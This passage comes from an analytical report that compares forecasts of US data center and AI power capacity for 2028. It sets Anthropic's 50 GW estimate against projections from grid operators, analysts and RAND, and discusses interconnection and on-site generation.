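Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to take 55 percent of data center electricity in 2030, or about 62 percent with their cooling and other overhead, but give no share for 2028. If the 2030 share already applied in 2028, AI would use 290 TWh. That is probably too high, since AI is growing faster than other data center uses. If those other uses already took as much electricity in 2028 as in 2030, AI would use about 220 TWh, which is probably too low. At the 50 percent utilization that Smith and colleagues use to estimate capacity, this range corresponds to 50 to 66 GW. At 80 percent it would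 be 31 to 41 GW, but such high utilization is hard to reconcile with inference servers that are often idle. Smith and colleagues count all the custom AI chips of companies such as Google as if they were installed in the United States, which pushes the result up.

SemiAnalysis has the highest forecast. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US buildout will go from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These appear to be yearly additions, because the report also expects the market for on-site power equipment at data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, which would make little sense if the country added only 84 GW in five years. The data vendor SynMax also reads the 21 GW as capacity that comes online in 2026 alone.

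If the additions grow steadily, they total about 51 GW over 2026 and 2027 and 93 GW by the end of 2028. If half to three-quarters of this is for AI, adding it to the 15 to 22.5 GW at the end of 2025 gives a US AI capacity of about 40 to 61 GW at the start of 2028 and 61 to 92 GW at the end. These totals count some capacity twice if companies bought chips in 2025 for buildings that opened in 2026.

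SynMax expects only 14 to 16 GW in 2026, because some projects in the 21 GW haven't cleared their land and others would have to be built faster than usual. If every year fell short by the same proportion, AI capacity at the end of 2028 would be about 46 to 75 GW. SemiAnalysis has defended its number. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that their forecasts for the end of 2026 had moved by less than 5 percent in six months, because most reported delays affected early-stage projects that they had never expected in 2026.

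Goldman Sachs expects total US data center capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027. If AI accounts for half of that, it would have around 48 GW at the start of 2028. The forecast depends heavily on growth in 2027. The American Public Power Association reports that Goldman Sachs expects additions of 36.3 GW that year, up from 13.6 GW in 2026 and 8.5 GW in 2025.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW for all US data centers in 2030, up 52 percent from its forecast seven months earlier. Its growth figures imply about 48 GW today, so steady growth would bring the total to roughly 82 GW at the end of 2028. BloombergNEF expects AI to take more than half of capacity, which suggests a little over 40 GW for AI at that point. In a separate projection based on chip sales, it found that limits on energy supply would leave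 US capacity 63 GW short of what the chips need by 2033.

Even the present total is uncertain. Goldman Sachs's figures imply about 45 GW of US data centers at the end of 2025, while S&P Global counts 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to data centers that year, including cryptocurrency mining. Six months earlier, S&P Global had forecast 58 GW.

None of these forecasts gives a figure for US AI capacity in 2028, so the last column depends on the assumptions above about growth, utilization and AI's share.

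| Source | Date | What it counts | Year | Value | Implied US AI capacity in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US AI data centers | 2030 | 30–70 GW | 22–37 GW at the start, 36–63 GW at the end |
| Wilson and colleagues | February 2026 | All US data centers and crypto, IT capacity | 2030 | 56–132 GW | 20–56 GW, before cooling |
| IEA | 2026 | Electricity use of AI-focused data centers, worldwide | 2030 | Triple | 29–44 GW at the end |
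| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | All US data centers | End of 2027 | 95 GW | About 48 GW at the start |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Electricity use of all US data centers | 2028 | 464 TWh | 50–66 GW at 50 percent utilization, 31–41 GW at 80 percent |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | June 2026 | Yearly additions, all US data centers | 2026 and 2030 | 21 GW and 84 GW | 40–61 GW at the start, 61–92 GW at the end |
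| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | US AI data centers | End of the decade | 100 GW | 32–41 GW at the start, 47–55 GW at the end |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | All US data centers | 2030 | 118 GW | A little over 40 GW at the end |

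## What do grid operators expect, and how much capacity is being built?

Grid operators start their forecasts from developers' requests for power, which utilities pass on to them. The operator then decides how much of the requested demand to count, and the forecast depends heavily on that decision. In 2026 the Texas operator gave two figures for the state's peak demand in 2032, one more than twice the other.

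### Three forecasts

PJM runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, a region that PJM (2025) estimates has about 40 percent of the country's data centers. Its newest forecast, from January, is in its *Load Forecast Report* (2026) and covers the summer peak for all customers, including homes and factories. PJM expects this peak to grow 3.6 percent a year to about 222 GW in 2036, Utility Dive reports. For 2028 it expects roughly 165 GW, 4.4 GW less than it forecast a year earlier.

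Large customers, mainly data centers, account for all of the growth PJM forecasts in the next few years. PJM adds their demand to a model of everyone else's. According to Modo Energy, the added demand grows by 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, while the total grows by 34.6 GW because other demand shrinks slightly.

PJM discounts the requests before adding them. It assumes that a new site takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its capacity, unless the utility can support a higher percentage. It also checks for growth that its economic model has already counted. If a 1-gigawatt data center opened in January 2027 and its demand rose steadily over 36 months, it would be halfway to 700 megawatts by summer 2028. PJM would then count about 350 megawatts for a site that Anthropic could count as a full gigawatt.

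PJM also checked its forecast against published national projections, including some from consultancies and BloombergNEF. It concluded that they support data center growth of up to about 30 GW in its region between 2025 and 2030. If the region accounts for 40 percent of national growth, that implies up to 75 GW nationwide. This doesn't independently confirm the analysts' forecasts, because PJM used some of them to check its own.

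In Texas, the gap between requests and a usable forecast is much wider. In April 2026, ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, published a preliminary forecast of about 368 GW of peak demand in 2032 (ERCOT, 2026). The record at the time was 85.5 GW. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives 278 GW for 2029, more than three times that record. Large customers accounted for over 250 GW of the 2032 figure, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. State rules required ERCOT to build the forecast from its utilities' data, and ERCOT (2026) later wrote that few stakeholders considered the result credible for market planning.

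ERCOT offered the state's Public Utility Commission two ways to reduce it. The first was to find out what share of the computing projects due to start by March 1, 2026 had done so, and discount the other projects accordingly. The second was to rely on "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first joint study of customers that want 75 megawatts or more. The commission chose the second in June.

Batch Zero separates mature projects, which receive all the power they requested, from those that ERCOT must still study to see how much the grid can reliably serve. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave the Texas Senate a preliminary count in late July:

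| Status in Batch Zero | Requested power |
|---|---|
| Mature, would receive the full amount | 65 GW |
| Mature or to be studied, not yet decided | 25 GW |
| To be studied | 114 GW |
| Excluded, no technical model submitted | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying earlier study | 274 GW |

More than half of the requested power therefore failed at the first stage. ERCOT also planned to check a sample of projects for equipment orders, land agreements and construction contracts. Projects that it moves from the mature group to the study group must post $50,000 per megawatt in financial security. For a 1 GW site that is $50 million, just over 0.1 percent of the roughly $37 billion that a 1 GW AI data center cost in 2025. A deposit this small will deter only the least serious developers, so checking documents is probably the better way to screen projects.

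Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, also told the senators to expect peak demand of about 175 GW in 2032 (Cobler 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). That is 84 GW above the record of 91.3 GW set in July 2026, and it includes demand from growth in population and industry.

The official replacement for the 368 GW forecast has been delayed. On August 3, the governor ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process and barred all of them from moving forward until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) gives BloombergNEF's estimate of the projects at risk. ERCOT issued conditional classifications in September (Baker Botts, *ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026) and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to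 complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). It recommended holding back the new forecast until the classifications are final (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation*, 2026).

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability on the continent, combines the forecasts of operators and utilities. Its latest long-term assessment, from January 2026, projects that summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW over ten years. That is 69 percent more than the previous edition's 132 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Utility Dive reports that NERC attributes most of the growth to new data centers.

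NERC collected these projections in mid-2025, before PJM lowered its near-term numbers. The next edition may also contain old data because ERCOT (2026) gave NERC a placeholder based on last year's forecast for large customers. ERCOT planned to replace it in September, but the audit delayed the new figures.

| Forecast | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, January 2026 | Summer peak, all customers | 2036 | About 222 GW |
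| PJM, January 2026 | Growth in peak demand from large customers | 2026–2031 | 35.1 GW |
| ERCOT, April 2026 | Peak, all customers, before adjustment | 2032 | 368 GW |
| ERCOT, July 2026 | Peak, all customers | 2032 | About 175 GW |
| NERC, January 2026 | Growth in summer peak, all customers, North America | Ten years | 224 GW |

### Why these numbers don't add up to a national total

These figures overlap, so it would be wrong to compare their sum with 50 GW. NERC's total already includes PJM and Texas. A developer can also request power for the same project from several utilities and build wherever it is available first, so one project can appear in two regions' forecasts.

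Much of the demand isn't for AI. Large customers include factories and cryptocurrency mines, and AI accounts for less than half of the electricity that data centers use today. Data centers made up about 90 percent of the 474 GW of requests that ERCOT was tracking in June, but that figure doesn't show how much of the data center demand is for AI.

Peak load also differs from installed capacity, as the example of the 1 GW site in PJM shows. Even for sites already running, ERCOT (2026) adds up the highest consumption each has ever reached, whenever that happened. This total can be higher than the sites' combined demand at any one moment and still lower than what the sites were built to draw.

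Grid forecasts can also miss AI capacity. Meta designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. The campus would count toward Anthropic's 50 GW but add nothing to PJM's load.

### Are the requests real?

Some of the strongest skeptics work in the power industry. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November 2026 that speculation by developers had inflated the queues across the country, "especially in ERCOT" (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra sells electricity and has a 20-year deal to supply an Amazon data center beside one of its nuclear plants, so it has little reason to play demand down. PJM executives have also warned that requests pushed forecasts to irrational levels, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated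 AI Boom*.

PJM's cut is only modest evidence for this view. It lowered the forecast peak by 2.6 percent for 2028 and 0.8 percent for 2031, and POWER Magazine reports that stricter vetting and new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy all contributed. PJM also raised its forecast of growth over the full decade. Boyd (2026), of PJM's planning staff, announced that the operator will compare its past data center forecasts with actual demand every May, which will be a better test.

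The consultancy Grid Strategies considers NERC's assessment too pessimistic. It argues that data centers may need much less power than expected, and that if this and three other assumptions were corrected, every region could meet its summer peak in 2030. This argument is about whether the grid can meet demand, and Anthropic's estimate could be right even if it can.

The reply to the skeptics is that a forecast for 2028 depends little on the queue, because a data center that takes 18 to 24 months to build must be under construction by the first half of 2027 to open before the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis found that most delays reported in 2026 affected early-stage projects. EPRI's low scenario excludes early-stage projects, and data centers' share of US electricity still roughly doubles by 2030. PJM separates firm requests, which have stronger commitments behind them, from non-firm ones, and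 it found so many firm requests that its share of the country's data centers may rise.

Both sides can be right, because most of the 368 GW in Texas may never be built, while the projects that matter for 2028 are already under construction. It is harder to say where those projects will get their power.

### From planned power to usable power

RAND estimated in April 2026 that about 82 GW of net capacity would be available by 2030, out of roughly 300 GW planned. Of that 82 GW, only 33 GW would come through the grid, and the other 49 GW would be behind the meter, at the customers' own sites.

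Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe several stages at which planned grid capacity shrinks. Some plants never open. Since 2020, projects totaling about 24 GW in PJM have collapsed after their developers signed connection agreements, mainly because of refused permits, supply delays and failed financing. Other plants open late. Gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

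Operators credit the plants that do open only with the power they can rely on when the grid is under most strain, which is less than the plants' full capacity. The strain is often greatest in the evening, when solar farms produce little. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, plus less than 10 GW of gas in both 2026 and 2027. After these discounts, they count barely 15 GW a year of new reliable capacity. New factories and other customers need part of that, and operators must also keep a reserve.

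On this estimate, the country's spare capacity runs out by 2027. PJM's auction for the year starting in mid-2027 has already fallen about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. The lower demand forecast then cut that shortfall to about 2.6 GW without any new power plants.

The consultancy Ascend Analytics found that more than 80 percent of the new large customers seeking a connection in Texas will not have generation to match their demand by 2030, according to *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026).

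In RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), published in June, researchers estimated how much capacity reforms could add by 2030. They began with 66 barriers, kept 17 that the federal government could help remove in time, and sorted them into four groups:

| Reform | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Better use of connection rights and faster connection studies | 65–130 GW |
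| Backup and on-site generation that supports the grid | 11–106 GW |
| Faster permits | 16–54 GW |
| Technology that gets more out of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW or more |

The total, 92 to 297 GW, is the sum of the rows. This total is generous because RAND also points out that faster permits achieve little while connections remain backlogged. The largest gain comes from letting new plants use connections that existing plants have but don't fully need. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on interconnection more than its emphasis on permits.

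### Building around the grid

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect data centers to have more than 40 GW of behind-the-meter power by 2028, almost as much as RAND's figure of 49 GW for 2030. They also expect on-site generation to supply well over half of the new data centers that open from 2028 on.

Developers choose on-site power mainly because it is faster. They typically ask for it to start in 2027 or 2028, while the dates utilities give them often slip toward 2030. Equipment has been easier to find than many people feared, because buyers turned from large turbines to fuel cells and gas engines. AI companies have also relaxed their reliability standards. Data centers traditionally had a target of 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI sites have a target of 99 percent, which allows about three and a half days,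 and have no backup generators.

Some sites combine grid power with on-site generation. Under the new Texas rules, a 1 GW data center can agree never to draw more than 100 megawatts from the grid and generate the rest itself. But some on-site arrangements add no new supply. Most of the announced Texas deals, about 2.9 GW in total, place a data center next to an existing power plant, which takes some of that plant's output away from other customers.

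On-site generation weakens Anthropic's premise that grid approvals would set the limit, because a developer with its own power plant can skip the wait for a connection and for new transmission lines. In July 2025, Anthropic doubted that anyone could build 5 GW of generation beside a single data center by 2028. A year later, several leading developers were planning sites of that size in Texas, though SemiAnalysis considers only a few of the announced ones credible.

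On-site gas generation still needs permits, fuel and land. The developer Crusoe, for example, has applied for a state air permit for up to 933 megawatts of gas generation at a Texas campus. Approvals are also only part of the reason for the grid's shortage. In PJM, permits caused 29 percent of the changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and the supply chain caused 23 percent, so faster permits would have left much of the delay in place.

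Anthropic's concern about timing remains well founded for developers that still depend on the grid. ERCOT plans to deliver the Batch Zero results in April 2027, with a power allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032. A company that waits for its allocation and then builds for 18 to 24 months will finish between October 2028 and April 2029.

### How much is running?

By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States had 15 to 22.5 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, depending on the US share of the world total. There are two ways to project this to the end of 2026. One is to apply the IEA's finding that the electricity use of AI data centers grew 50 percent in 2025. Another year at that rate gives 22 to 34 GW. The other is to add the new data centers expected in 2026, which SynMax puts at 14 to 16 GW and SemiAnalysis at 21 GW. If half to three-quarters of that is for AI, the total is 22 to 38 GW.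 The two ranges are similar, partly because both start from the same uncertain estimate.

If growth continues at 50 percent, the United States reaches Anthropic's figure either a year early or just in time:

| US share of world AI capacity | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 GW | 22 GW | 34 GW | 51 GW |
| Three-quarters | 22 GW | 34 GW | 51 GW | 76 GW |

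Reaching 50 GW by the end of 2028 requires growth of 31 to 49 percent a year. Growth like that of 2025 would be enough, though only barely if the required rate is 49 percent. The IEA's figure is an imperfect guide to American capacity because it is worldwide and measures electricity use, which lags behind construction when new sites take months to fill. The IEA also expects growth to slow.

The requirement looks less extreme in gigawatts. Growing from 22–34 GW at the end of 2026 to 50 GW at the end of 2028 would require 8 to 14 GW of new AI capacity a year. The construction counts imply that developers will add 7 to 16 GW in 2026, so they would need to roughly maintain that pace. To reach 50 GW by the start of 2028, they would have to add 16 to 28 GW in 2027.

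Little of this capacity is in giant sites. The largest, xAI's Colossus 2, needs around 1.2 GW including cooling and other overhead, which is 3 to 5 percent of the national total. Reaching 50 GW would take about 40 sites of that size.

Anthropic's contracts are much larger than anything now running. The 15 GW it had reportedly secured by October 2026 would be 30 percent of its national estimate. Anthropic had four or five leading developers in mind in 2025, and an equal split of 50 GW would give each of them 10 to 12.5 GW, less than Anthropic has already contracted for. But contracted capacity can take years to come online. The Amazon data center beside Vistra's nuclear plant, for example, will not draw its full 1.2 GW until 2032.
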